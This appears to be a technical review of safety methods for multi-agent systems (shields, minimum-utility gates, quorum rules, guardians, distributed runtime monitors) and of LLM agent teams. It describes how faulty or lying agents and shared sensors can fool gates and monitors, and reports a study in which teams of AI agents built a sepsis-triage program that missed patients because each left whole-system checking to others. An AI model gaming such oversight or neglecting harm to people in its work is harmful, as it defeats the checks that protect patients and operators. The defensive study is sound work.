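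Brorholt and colleagues computed one car's shield for the full 200-metre range in 6.5 seconds and reused it for all nine controlled cars in a line of ten. They then trained the cars one at a time to drive close together, scoring them on the total gap, where lower is better. The trained cars scored 26,435, compared with 71,871 for shielded cars that acted at random. The best unshielded cars, trained with the standard algorithm MAPPO, scored 16,854, but they did so by driving close enough to risk a crash.

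In a second test, ten units of a chemical plant passed liquid to one another. The safety rule was that no tank may overflow and the last two may not run empty. Unit 9 could keep liquid in its tank only if the units that supplied it also had liquid, so the engineers required every unit to keep its tank from running empty. Computing the shields took less than a second. The trained units reached a cost of 172, compared with 291 for MAPPO and 292 for a shielded central controller.

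Brorholt and colleagues don't count the safe joint actions that their shields rule out, but some are lost in the plant because the promises forbid the first eight tanks from running empty, which the original rule allowed. The engineers also had to write the promises by hand, which Brorholt and colleagues call "an art".

Adalat and colleagues allow circular promises by checking them all together. For each situation, a program looks for a block of actions in which every combination satisfies all the promises and leads to another situation with such a block. The program would reject the faulty pair of shields for A and B because their block includes both arms entering. It would accept a promise that B always holds position. A could then enter or hold, so the group would keep two of its three safe joint actions, rather than the one it keeps under worst-case reasoning.

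In one test problem, a runner must pass through two doors to reach a goal. Each door stays open only while a helper stands on a plate. Until the runner reaches the goal, it must always have a way back. Without promises, the runner's shield has to allow for a helper walking away, so it never lets the runner through a door. Once the helpers promise to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, the shield lets it through.

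In three of the six test problems, including this one, no set of individual shields could enforce the chosen rule without promises. Where such shields existed, adding promises raised the reward close to that of a shielded central controller.

The program also finds the promises automatically, by trying combinations of simple rules. In the largest problems, it tried up to 12,001 combinations and found up to 390 safe ones. The agents then learn by trial which safe combination earns the highest reward. They switch combinations only between runs, so every run follows a set of promises that the program has checked. The agents may still miss the best safe behaviour if no combination on the list allows it.

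### Agents that see only part of the state

Most of these methods assume that the agents can observe everything relevant to safety. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) builds shields for agents that see only their surroundings and cannot communicate. Each shield tracks every situation that fits what its agent has seen so far, and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. If no action is, the shield fails, and the designer needs a fallback.

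In the extreme case, two agents see nothing but must reach their targets without colliding. A shield that considers only the current observation is useless because the observation never changes. A designer can instead write out a sequence of safe positions, and each shield can keep its agent to that sequence by counting steps. An automatic check of all possible behaviour found no chance of a collision or a shield failure. However, this method leaves the agents almost no freedom of choice.

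Yang and Yoshida also compared two more general shields. The cautious one permits only joint actions that are safe in every situation the group might be in. The permissive one handles each combination of the agents' observations separately, so it has fewer situations to cover at once. The table gives results for agents that chose at random among their permitted actions on a grid of 16 squares with nine obstacles. An agent with a viewing distance of 0 cannot see its surroundings.

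| Agents | Viewing distance | Shield | Collided | Shield failed | All reached targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | None | 72.7% | 0% | 27.3% |
| 2 | 2 | Cautious | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 2 | Permissive | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 | 0 | Permissive | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | – | None | 96.9% | 0% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 2 | Permissive | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 1 | Permissive | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |

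The cautious shield never failed, but it mostly kept the agents where they were. In a separate test on a smaller grid, trained agents with this shield did only slightly better than random ones. The permissive shield let far more agents reach their targets, but it was reliable only when they had good information. With three agents, reducing the viewing distance from two squares to one raised the failure rate from 2.2 to 41.4 percent.

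The safety rule in these tests lets agents swap places, so robots would need a stricter rule that permits fewer joint actions.

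## How does one agent's gate limit another agent's fault?

Most of the gates and shields described so far rely on agents that score truthfully and then do what the group approved. Suppose instead that arm C has a fault while A and B work correctly. C might propose a dangerous action, report too high a score, report too low a score or none at all, depart from the approved action, or share a faulty sensor with the other two arms. The gate is good at blocking dangerous proposals, but it cannot correct a movement that has already begun or detect an error that affects all three scores in the same way.

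### C proposes a dangerous action

In the three-arm cell, a planning program normally proposes the joint actions. Suppose each arm may also propose one, and a bug makes C propose to swing through the centre while A is placing a housing there. A scores the proposal 0.10, B 0.90 and C 0.95. A's score is below the threshold of 0.60, so the gate blocks the action. The coordinator can do this without detecting that C is faulty, because it checks every proposal in the same way.

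A dangerous proposal gets through if C's score is the only one that covers the danger and the fault affects that score too. Suppose C's controller has the wrong weight for a heavy piece. C then proposes to lift the piece and gives the lift a high score. A and B would not be hit if the piece fell, so they also score the lift highly, and C drops the piece.

C can also hold up the group by proposing too often. If it sends a new proposal whenever the coordinator finishes with the last one, A and B never get a turn, even though the gate rejects all of C's proposals. The coordinator can prevent this by accepting only one proposal from each arm per round.

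### C reports too high a score

Suppose C always reports 1, the highest possible score. A score of 1 can never be lower than the other two, so

min(U_A, U_B, 1) = min(U_A, U_B)

The gate effectively checks only A and B. If an action passes, their utilities are still at least θ, and only C loses its protection. In a larger group where f of the n agents always report 1, the gate effectively checks the minimum over the other n − f agents.

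With the minimum, unlike an average, C's false score cannot make up for a low score from A or B.

However, A and B stay protected only if their scores do not depend on C's data. Suppose A calculates its clearance from the position that C broadcasts, and each centimetre of clearance adds 0.02 to A's utility. If C broadcasts a position that is 10 cm too far away, A's score is 0.20 too high. A then follows its instructions exactly but reports 0.70 when its true utility is 0.50, and the gate permits an action that A should have blocked.

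The designers can avoid this by giving A and B their own view of C, for instance from sensors on each arm. If A and B have to use C's broadcasts, a margin can cover ordinary errors but not a tampered controller. If they assumed that C could be anywhere within its reach, they would never enter the centre.

### C reports too low a score, or none

If C always reports 0 or sends no score, the gate refuses every joint action, so one faulty arm stops the whole group.

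The designers could restore progress by accepting an action once n − f of the n agents approve it, where f is the number of faults they want to tolerate. With three arms and f = 1, two scores of 0.60 or more are enough, so C can no longer block A and B.

But the coordinator cannot tell whether a low score comes from a fault or from a real danger. If C is healthy and scores an action at 0.20 because its grip is slipping, A and B can now outvote it. In general, an action can pass even when up to f healthy agents score it below θ. Suppose a group of ten requires eight approvals. If two faulty agents falsely approve an action and six healthy agents correctly approve it, the action passes although the other two healthy agents are in danger.

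Quorum rules come from systems in which the voters are interchangeable. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, describe a way to run copies of a service on several computers so that it survives arbitrary faults, including malicious attacks. He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, extend the theory to software agents that vote on changes to a computer system. Of N agents, up to f may behave arbitrarily. Up to e of the others may wrongly approve a bad change, and up to u of the others may fail to approve a good one. The required number of approvals, q, then has to meet three conditions:

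- *No bad change passes:* q > f + e, because at most f + e agents approve a bad change.
- *Good changes pass:* q ≤ N − f − u, because the group can count on only that many approvals.
- *Conflicting changes cannot both pass:* 2q − N > f. Two sets of q approvals share at least 2q − N agents. If that is more than f, at least one agent that follows the rules would have had to approve both changes, which the rules forbid.

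With N = 10, f = 1, e = 2 and u = 1, the group can require six, seven or eight approvals. Unanimity can guarantee progress only if f and u are both zero. Designers have to estimate e and u by testing the agents on cases with known answers.

These conditions assume all the agents answer the same question, so one agent's approval can replace another's. The n − f rule therefore suits a shared question, such as whether a worker has entered the cell, but not local utilities, because A's approval contains no information about C's grip.

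Another way to restore progress is to remove C from the group. *No Need to Stop the Fleet* (2026) proposes this for automated vehicles in factories and warehouses, where a fleet-wide emergency stop may not be acceptable. The method fences off a "dead zone" around the problem and reroutes the other vehicles. In the three-arm cell, this works only if someone can lock C in place. Otherwise the dead zone would have to cover the centre, which C can reach, and A and B would have nothing to do. C also has to be in a safe state before it is locked. If it is holding a heavy piece with a weak grip, the arms must first deal with the piece.

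### C departs from the approved action

Suppose all three arms score an action correctly and the gate approves it, but C's motor controller then fails and swings C into the centre. Stricter scoring would not have prevented this, because the gate checked the plan and the fault arose while C was carrying it out. The cell needs a second gate, between C's controller and its motors, that keeps working when the controller fails.

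Engineers met the same problem in vehicle networks, where many small computers, called nodes, share one communication line. A faulty node that transmits all the time can block every other node, a failure known as a "babbling idiot". Kopetz and Bauer's *The Time-Triggered Architecture* describes a network that gives each node a fixed time slot for sending. A separate device, the bus guardian, has a copy of the schedule and physically disconnects any node that tries to send outside its slot.

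When the developers deliberately introduced faults into a prototype, they found that the guardian had to be independent of the node. Kopetz and Bauer write that the guardian should ideally have its own clock and power supply and sit some distance from the node, so that one local accident cannot destroy both. Such a guardian was too expensive for mass-market products, so the developers put the guardians of a later prototype on the same chip as the node. Kopetz and Bauer consider this enough for systems that can safely shut down when they detect a fault.

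Guardians also deal with messages that some nodes accept and others reject as late, which may happen when a message ends very close to the end of its slot. In a gate without a coordinator, such a message could lead A to count C's approval while B does not, so that A starts alone. Pfeifer and von Henke (2007) explain in *Modular Formal Analysis of the Central Guardian in the Time-Triggered Architecture* that the guardian blocks a message unless the node starts sending it early enough in its slot for the whole message to fit.

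On its own, the network's protocol tolerates only limited faults. For example, it assumes that a failed message fails for every working node and that no node sends outside its slot. Pfeifer and von Henke used a theorem prover to check that guardians let the network tolerate a wider range of node faults. They proved that every working node accepts a correct message from a working sender, that working nodes agree on which messages are correct, and that they accept a message only from the node assigned to that slot. A minimum-utility gate depends on this last property, because A would lose its guarantee if C could send a score in A's name. The proofs assume that the guardians themselves work and still require that only a limited number of components fail at once.

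In the cell, a guardian could control the power to C's motors. It would read from the dispatch message which region C may occupy and for how long, and measure C's position with its own sensor. If C left its region, the guardian would cut the power and apply the brakes. C needs some distance to stop, so its region cannot touch A's. If C moves at 50 cm per second, the guardian takes 0.1 seconds to react and the brakes slow C by 250 cm per second every second, C travels 5 cm before the brakes act and another 5 cm while stopping. The gap between the two regions must be at least 10 cm. This guardian is easy to verify because it needs no model of the task, but it permits anything C does inside its region, including dropping a piece.

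A guardian is less precise when no fixed schedule exists. In *An Analysable Bus-Guardian for Event-Triggered Communication*, Broster and Burns consider networks where nodes send whenever something happens. The guardian cannot detect every node that sends too much, but it can limit how much extra traffic gets past it. Designers can include the most that can get past when they calculate the longest time a message might take.

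The second gate can also check whether an action still makes sense. *LEASH* (2026) describes three gates for a robot that an AI planner controls. One checks the instruction before planning, and another checks each skill before it starts. Because the situation may change during a skill, a third "commit gate" checks operations such as pouring or opening the gripper immediately before they happen. In the cell, such a check could stop C from releasing a piece if the tray had moved since dispatch. But all three gates in *LEASH* get their scores from a decision model and use the same safety policy, so a mistake in the policy could affect all of them.

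### A verified controller for each agent

A guardian that only cuts the power is unsuitable for agents that cannot always stop safely. In *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020) instead give every agent its own copy of the Simplex architecture, with an unverified controller for the task, a verified one for safety and a switch between them. Each agent switches controllers independently, using only its own state and those of its neighbours.

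The switch depends on a score h for each pair of neighbours, and on similar scores for each agent's own limits. A score is zero at the edge of the *recoverable* states, from which the verified controllers can still keep the agents safe. For two robots that must not collide, the score is

h = √(4a(d − d_min)) − v

where a is the maximum acceleration of each robot, d is the distance between them, d_min is the smallest permitted distance, and v is the speed at which they are approaching each other. The square root is the highest approach speed from which they can still brake in time. With a = 5 and d_min = 2, two robots that are 3.25 apart can brake from an approach speed of √(20 × 1.25) = 5. If they are approaching at exactly 5, h is zero and both must brake fully at once.

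Let λ be the most that h can fall in one control period if both robots act in the worst possible way. The switching rule is then:

- If any score is below its λ, change to the verified controller.
- Once every score is above mλ, where m is greater than 1, change back.

For example, if λ is 0.5 and m is 3, an agent switches to the verified controller when a score drops below 0.5 and switches back when all its scores exceed 1.5. The gap between the two thresholds keeps the agent from switching at every step.

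Mehmood and colleagues divide each pair's safety constraint equally between the two agents, so that their verified controllers can keep the pair safe without exchanging plans. If two approaching robots must together reduce their approach speed by at least 4 units per second, each contributes at least 2. This rules out some safe combinations, such as one robot contributing 4 and the other nothing, but neither robot has to know what the other will do.

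The safety proof uses induction over control periods. Suppose every pair is in a recoverable state. If at least one robot in a pair is using its unverified controller, the pair's score must be at least λ, because otherwise that robot would have switched. Even the worst actions then cannot take the score below zero in one period. If both robots are using their verified controllers, each contributes its half and the pair remains recoverable. In both cases the next state is recoverable, so a group that starts in a recoverable state stays safe.

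Mehmood and colleagues tested the method in three simulations:

- *A flock of 15 robots.* The unverified controller was a standard flocking program that does not guarantee collision avoidance. On its own, it repeatedly let robots come too close before the flock settled after about 40 seconds. With the switches, every robot kept its distance and the flock settled after about 18 seconds. The robots used their verified controllers for an average of only 2.47 percent of the time.
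- *Four ground rovers.* Their unverified controllers drove straight from one waypoint to the next and ignored the other rovers, which put them on a collision course. With the switches, they stayed far enough apart.
- *A small power grid.* The verified controllers took over when the voltage neared its upper limit, and it stayed within the safe range.

In each simulation, the dangerous behaviour came from the unverified controller. The architecture is designed for this kind of fault. C's planner may be buggy or malicious, but the verified controller takes over before the group leaves the recoverable states. But the theorem requires every agent to have a working switch and verified controller. If C's switch fails, C may not contribute its half of the braking. Suppose A and C are 3.25 apart and each is moving towards the other at 2.5. If A brakes fully and C does not brake, A stops after half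 a second, when they are 1.375 apart. This is below the minimum of 2, and C is still moving towards A.

The proof also needs the verified controller to find an action that satisfies all its constraints, which may be impossible for a robot with many close neighbours. In the journal version, Mehmood, Roy and colleagues (2022) state this condition explicitly and extend the switching rule to avoid states where no such action exists.

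If C might not cooperate at all, A and B have to keep the group safe by themselves. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) describes controllers that choose the normal agents' actions so that the group stays in its safe set even if the adversarial agents behave as badly as possible. In *Distributed Safety Critical Control among Uncontrollable Agents Using Reconstructed Control Barrier Functions*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) address the related case where an agent's safety constraint depends on other agents whose states it does not know. Each agent estimates those states and meets a stricter constraint, which guarantees that it also meets the original one.

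Such methods work only if A and B can act in time. If A needs 0.5 seconds to leave the centre and C can get there in 0.3 seconds, A is safe only if it never enters. A guardian on C's motors would let A use the centre, because the guardian would limit what C can do.

### All three arms rely on one faulty sensor

Suppose all three arms locate one another with a single overhead camera, and someone knocks it so that its measurements are 10 cm off. Each arm calculates its score correctly, but from the wrong positions. The arms report 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, and the gate permits a joint action that ends in a collision. The scores agree, so nothing in them suggests a fault.

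He and Yu's "honest quorum problem" is the same failure among software agents. In their example, several agents review a request to give an account write access to a live system. They all follow the voting rules and examine the same evidence, and enough of them approve, but the change breaks a security boundary. If a single event can mislead enough agents to approve a request, a wrong approval is at least as likely as that event. Adding copies of the same agents cannot lower that minimum. Using different programs may not help much either. He and Yu cite a classic experiment in which Knight and Leveson found that separately written versions of a program can fail on the same inputs.

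In a second paper, *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) count how many separate faults a group can withstand. They list the possible root faults, such as a corrupted data feed or an error in one reviewer, and which reviewers each could mislead. The group's *structural epistemic cut* is the smallest number of root faults that could mislead enough reviewers to approve an action.

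Suppose three of five reviewers share a data feed. If three approvals are enough, a fault in that feed can produce all three, so the cut is 1. If all five must approve, the other two reviewers must also fail, each for its own reason, so the cut is 3. The table compares this group with two others.

| Approvals required | Five separate feeds | Three reviewers share a feed | All five share a feed |
|---|---|---|---|
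| 3 of 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Adding reviewers without raising the required number of approvals does not help. With two more independent reviewers and a three-of-seven rule, the three reviewers on the shared feed can still approve an action by themselves. Moving one of those three to a separate feed works better because it raises the cut from 1 to 2 under the original three-of-five rule.

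A minimum-utility gate requires every agent's approval, but each agent's utility covers different dangers, so designers have to count how many faults would let a bad action through for each danger. Only C's score covers C's grip, so one faulty grip sensor is enough to let a bad lift through. A collision between A and B lowers both their scores, so it takes two faults to let one through if the arms have separate sensors, but only one if they share the overhead camera. Giving the arms separate cameras would protect against that single fault, but adding a fourth arm that used the overhead camera would not.

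He and Yu illustrate the difference by simulating three reviewers when a fault corrupts one source of evidence. If all three reviewers used that source and two approvals were enough, they approved 97.3 percent of unsafe actions. Labelling the reviewers as different AI models barely changed this (96.8 percent), but giving them separate sources reduced it to 6.7 percent. When all three had to approve, the figures were 74.4 percent with a shared source and 0.1 percent with separate ones. He and Yu chose the simulated reviewers' error rates, so these results confirm the arithmetic but do not show how often real models would be misled.

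He and Yu also propose a controller that traces the evidence behind each vote and rejects an approval if its cut is too small. If it cannot determine whether two reviewers share a source, it assumes that they do. The coordinator in the cell could apply a similar rule by having each arm list the sensors behind its score. An incomplete or false list would make the group look more robust than it is.

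Agents can also become dependent on one another by discussing their scores. *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (2026) gives an example of five agents that each have a 30 percent chance of wrongly approving an action. If they judge independently and all five must approve, the chance of a wrong approval is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 percent. If they average their views before voting, they all vote the same way, so three wrong views are enough to make all five approve wrongly. The chance of a wrong approval rises to 16.3 percent.

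Averaging would undo a minimum-utility gate in the same way, because the coordinator would receive the mean instead of C's low score. The arms should therefore send their scores to the coordinator before they learn one another's.

### Agents that leave the checking to others

Software agents with separate data can still share a weakness, because each may leave the checking to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers. The study used five of Anthropic's Claude models, and all the agents in a team ran on the same model.

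In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to detect at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis. Meeting the detection goal required treating 27 of them at $4,000 each, for a total of $108,000, or an average of $1,080 across all 100 patients.

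Teams built programs that missed more cases. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 point for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. But more capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models.

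To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts of the sepsis task and check whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that the program was harming patients, and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview agents did all three less often than single agents. Each programmer was responsible for one module, and a problem in the whole program could be outside all of them. Across all five models, the detection rate was 24 points higher for single agents than for teams, but the difference shrank to 4 points after a statistical adjustment for these three behaviours. In the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

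In some teams, Srinivasan and colleagues required a reviewer to approve each programmer's work, but no version of this reliably closed the gap. They tried separate reviewers, programmers who reviewed one another, and reviews by the manager, and in some versions they told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the system's safety did not reliably close the gap either.

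In the most reliable solution, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system and made one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file. In the sepsis task, this raised the detection rate by 32 points over ordinary teams. In the news task, it brought teams to within a few points of single agents for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

In the reviewed teams, each agent scored only its own module, so every module could pass even if the complete program was dangerous. A designer could instead have one agent test the complete program and include that agent's score in the minimum, so that a problem with the program as a whole can block dispatch.

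## How can monitors spread across the agents detect a violation?

The gate can't block an action after dispatch, but a runtime monitor can still detect that arm A has left its path or that a worker has reached into the cell. In a group, the relevant events often happen in different places, so several monitors, one beside each agent, may have to combine their observations.

### Why one observer may not be enough

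A single monitor would be simpler, but every event would have to be sent to it. *Decentralised LTL monitoring* (Bauer and Falcone, 2011) illustrates the problem with a car that warns when any occupied seat's belt is unfastened above a certain speed. A central monitor would need constant readings from every seat, and these would compete with urgent messages on the car's shared communication line.

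*A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (Sánchez, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) describes other obstacles. Without a common clock, it may be impossible to tell which of two distant events came first. Components can fail separately, and confidentiality rules may stop one organisation from sharing its data with another's monitor.

Each monitor gives a verdict of "true", "false" or "not yet known". For a rule that something must never happen, the verdict stays "not yet known" as long as the agents obey the rule.

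### Passing on the rest of the rule

Bauer and Falcone's monitors write the rule in linear temporal logic, the language that also serves for shields. Let *a* mean that A is in the centre and *b* that B is. The rule that they are never there together is

G ¬(a ∧ b)

where G means "at every step from now on", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". After each step, a monitor splits the rule into a condition on that step and the same rule for all later steps. It then fills in what it has observed. Suppose A is in the centre at step 0. A's monitor can replace *a* with "true", but it has no data about B, so it leaves an open question, b₀ ("B was in the centre at step 0"):

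¬(true ∧ b₀) ∧ G ¬(a ∧ b) = ¬b₀ ∧ G ¬(a ∧ b)

At every step, each monitor does the following.

1. It reads its own agent's events and adds any formulas that have arrived from other monitors.
2. It rewrites the combined formula.
3. If the result is simply "true" or "false", it reports that verdict.
4. If a question about the past remains open, it sends the whole formula to a monitor that can answer the oldest one. It then has nothing to check until another formula arrives.

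In this trace, A is in the centre at steps 0 and 1, and B enters at step 1. Both have left by step 2.

| Step | In the centre | A's monitor | B's monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | Sends ¬b₀ ∧ G ¬(a ∧ b) to B's monitor | B is outside, so step 0 was safe; keeps G ¬(a ∧ b) |
| 1 | A and B | Has nothing to check | Confirms ¬b₀; sends ¬a₁ ∧ G ¬(a ∧ b) to A's monitor |
| 2 | Neither | A was in the centre at step 1, so the verdict is false | Has nothing to check |

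The verdict comes at least one step after the violation, because a message sent in one step arrives in the next, and it can take longer when the facts are spread over more monitors. Suppose the air supply cannot drive all three grippers at full pressure, and all three reach full pressure at step 0. Each monitor starts with one of the three facts needed for a verdict. After one exchange, A's and B's monitors each have two, and the verdict follows at step 2. Bauer and Falcone prove that n monitors reach a verdict at most n steps later than a single monitor that receives all the facts at once.

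The monitors take longer to reach a verdict but send far fewer messages. Bauer and Falcone generated 1,000 random formulas for a system with three components and compared their method with a central monitor that received a message from every component at every step. The local monitors sent about a quarter as many messages. For rules that forbid something from ever happening, they sent 8 percent as many (an average of 38 compared with 469) and needed only about half a step longer to reach a verdict.

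These figures cover the number of messages but not their size. Cornebize and Falcone (2014), in *Efficient and Generalized Decentralized Monitoring of Regular Languages*, report that the rewritten formulas keep growing and become a heavy burden after about 100 events. Their monitors use an automaton instead. Each monitor keeps a list of the states the whole system might be in, given what it has observed, and crosses states off as messages arrive. It gives a verdict once all the remaining states lead to the same one. For the two arms, the automaton needs only the states "safe so far" and "violated". While A is in the centre, its monitor has to keep both states on the list until it receives a message from B's monitor.

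This method also works when messages take arbitrarily long or communication stops for a while, provided that no message is lost and the monitors share a clock. But such delays and interruptions may make the verdict arbitrarily late.

### Separate rules for separate parts

The monitors described so far all check one rule for the whole system. *On the Monitoring of Decentralized Specifications* (El-Hokayem and Falcone, 2018) lets engineers write a separate rule for each part, and a monitor can use another monitor's verdict as an input. In the cell, C's monitor could check C's grip, and B's monitor could check that the screwdriver is clear of the fixture. A third monitor could then use their verdicts to check that both conditions hold whenever C lifts a piece, without receiving any force or position readings.

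Before using such a set of rules, engineers have to check that each monitor can run on a component that provides the data it needs, and that every monitor can reach a verdict. Splitting a rule carelessly can make a verdict impossible. For example, a single monitor can immediately reject the rule "*a* happens infinitely often, and *a* does not happen infinitely often" because it contradicts itself. But if two monitors take one half each, neither can ever reach a verdict, because no finite record shows whether something will happen infinitely often. El-Hokayem and Falcone give algorithms for both checks.

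### Clocks that agree only approximately

In the trace above, step 1 was the same step for both monitors. In practice, each computer has its own clock, and synchronisation only keeps the difference between clocks below some limit ε. *Stream-based Decentralized Runtime Verification* (Ganguly and Bonakdarpour, 2023) handles this by calculating every answer consistent with the clock readings and ε.

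Suppose ε is 2, so two clocks can differ by at most one tick. By A's clock, A is in the centre until tick 5 and outside from tick 6. By B's clock, B enters at tick 6. To evaluate the rule at tick 6, a monitor has to consider each arm's readings from ticks 5, 6 and 7. Some combinations put both arms in the centre and others do not, so the answer is the set {true, false}. If B waited until tick 8, every combination would be safe.

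The method treats readings as streams of values, so it can calculate numbers as well as verdicts. In one example, stream x might be 3 or 5 at a given moment and stream y might be 1 or 3, so their sum is 4, 6 or 8. A monitor could calculate the possible values of the lowest local utility in the same way, and a cautious gate would then use the smallest of them.

Each monitor sees only part of the data, so the monitors exchange partly solved equations, much as Bauer and Falcone's monitors exchange partly solved formulas. This can take a lot of communication because there are many possible orderings. The upper bound contains the factor ε raised to the number of streams, which for ε = 2 is 8 with three streams and 1,024 with ten. Ganguly and Bonakdarpour also assume that no monitor fails and no message is lost.

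### Monitors that crash

If a monitor might crash and messages can take any length of time, the other monitors cannot tell a crashed monitor from a slow one. They may have to give verdicts based on different information. Bonakdarpour, Fraigniaud and colleagues show in *Decentralized Asynchronous Crash-Resilient Runtime Verification* that three or even four possible verdicts may be too few in this setting.

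Their example is a rule that an acknowledgement must follow a request and never come before it. Suppose a monitor has observed only an acknowledgement. The verdict "false" would be premature, since another monitor may have observed the request, but "true" would also be unjustified. Four verdicts are enough for one monitor that sees everything: true, false, true so far and false so far. But with two such request-and-acknowledgement pairs and two unreliable monitors, four verdicts cannot distinguish all the good runs from the bad ones.

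The number needed depends on how many times the answer can flip as more facts about the current state come in. Bonakdarpour and colleagues call this the rule's *alternation number*, k. The request rule holds when there are no events. Adding a request makes it false so far, and adding the acknowledgement makes it true again, so k is 2. For two pairs of requests and acknowledgements, k is 4. The rule for arms A and B can flip only once, from true to false, so k is 1.

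For every k, some rule with alternation number k needs at least k + 1 different verdicts, but 2⌈k/2⌉ + 4 are always enough, where ⌈k/2⌉ is k/2 rounded up. Six are therefore enough for the two arms and eight for the two request pairs. The extra verdicts express degrees of certainty. Anyone who collects the monitors' verdicts can work out which of the four basic verdicts a central monitor would have given.

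The theory behind these results may not apply to moving robots. *Asynchronous Fault-Tolerant Language Decidability for Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems* (2025) notes that the original model in this line of research assumes that the monitored system does not change state.

### Monitors that lie

Another defence is to have several monitors observe the same events. *On the Solvability of Sound Distributed Verification under Byzantine Faults* (Rodríguez, Bonakdarpour and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much the monitors' observations must overlap for every working monitor to reconstruct the complete run when up to t monitors are faulty.

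- If faulty monitors only crash, at least t + 1 monitors must observe each event, so that one witness survives.
- If they can also lie, at least 2t + 1 must observe each event. Up to t witnesses may hide it, which still leaves t + 1 truthful reports. The t liars cannot produce that many reports of an event that never happened.

Both numbers are the minimum overlap needed for any method to work. To guard against one lying monitor, at least three monitors must observe each event, so in a cell with only three monitors, each must observe every event. The coordinator also needs t + 1 matching verdicts, here two, because a single verdict could come from the lying monitor.

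Rodríguez and colleagues connect their result to Chainlink, a network whose nodes report prices to blockchains. They cite an analysis in which a dishonest leader could shift the reported price of the cryptocurrency Ether by up to 8.47 percent without leaving a trace.

The theorem covers monitors that misreport what they observed, but not faulty sensors, so three monitors that share the misaligned overhead camera could all be wrong. It also guarantees only that working monitors eventually reach the right answer, which may be too late to stop an arm.

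### What could the agent have known?

Software agents also act on information that may be out of date. In *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, Bollig (2026) describes a team of language-model agents that reviews changes to a program. A TestRunner agent runs tests, a Security agent looks for vulnerabilities and a Committer decides whether to merge the change. Suppose the tests pass and the Committer receives that result. A later test then fails, but the Committer decides before the message about it arrives.

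A monitor that read a complete log, ordered by sending time, would find the failure and count the merge as a violation. Causal Past Logic instead checks the rule against the Committer's *causal past*, which contains only the events that could have influenced its decision. The rule requires that the tests and the security scan each passed with no later failure visible, and that both results concern the version under consideration. The merge goes ahead because the failure is not in the Committer's causal past.

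Each agent tracks the causal past with a list of counts called a vector clock. Each count is the number of one agent's events that the list's owner could have learned about, directly or through others. Every message carries the sender's list and the latest values that the rules need. Suppose the Committer's count for the TestRunner is 5. If a message arrives with a count of 7, the Committer adopts the newer values. If the message has a count of 3, the Committer keeps its own, so late messages cannot overwrite newer information.

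Bollig proved that this procedure always gives the answer the logic defines, and checked the proof with the program Lean. In the code-review example, monitoring took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a separate test, the added data grew from 1.1 to 17 kilobytes when the number of agents rose from 2 to 32.

Rules in this logic can be tricky to write because each condition must apply to the right agent's history. Bollig gave a coding agent based on the GPT-6 Astra model two tasks, three times each. All six finished workflows were correct, although in one run the agent first applied a condition to the wrong history and found the mistake through its own tests.

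The logic gives a fair standard for judging the Committer, because the Committer could not have acted on a message it had not received. But it does not make the merge safe. Designers could also make the Committer request a fresh result from the TestRunner before any action that is hard to undo, just as the coordinator in the cell asks for new scores before every joint action.

### Rules that another department holds

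Sometimes an agent lacks a relevant fact because nobody is allowed to send it. In an example from *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (Wu and Gong, 2026), a research department is working on a secret project called Titan. Its agent writes in an internal log that it has fixed a bug in Titan. A marketing agent reads the log and drafts an email telling customers about the improvement. Each action looks reasonable to the agent that takes it, but together they reveal the project.

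Wu and Gong show that no check limited to the marketing agent's own information can reliably prevent this, because the same log entry could concern a project that is not secret, and the agent could not distinguish the two cases.

Distributed Sentinel places a small program called a sidecar beside each agent to intercept its messages and tool calls. The research sidecar attaches a signed token to the log entry, identifying the source and the restrictions on it. When the marketing agent tries to send its email, its sidecar queries the research sidecar to check whether information from that source may go outside the company. The marketing department receives only a yes-or-no answer. In this case it is no, so the marketing sidecar blocks the email. The token stays with the information regardless of its wording, so the restriction should survive even if an agent rewrites "Titan bug fix" as "stability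 improvements".

Wu and Gong tested the system on their own benchmark of 200 scenarios, 160 violations and 40 safe ones. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of violations that a system blocks with the share of its blocks that are correct. The table also includes a hypothetical system that blocks everything. The number of safe scenarios that Distributed Sentinel blocked follows from its published scores.

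| System | Violations blocked | Safe scenarios blocked | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 48% | 0 of 40 | 0.65 |
| Language model judging one action at a time | 74% | 0 of 40 | 0.85 |
| Distributed Sentinel | 96% | about 11 of 40 | 0.95 |
| Blocking everything | 100% | 40 of 40 | 0.89 |

Since four fifths of the scenarios were violations, needless refusals barely lower F1, and blocking everything would score higher than both simpler systems. The results for each kind of violation are more informative. When agents could infer a secret by combining harmless-looking data, the two simpler systems caught none of the violations and Distributed Sentinel caught 95 percent. Without the tokens, Distributed Sentinel's overall F1 fell to 0.53.

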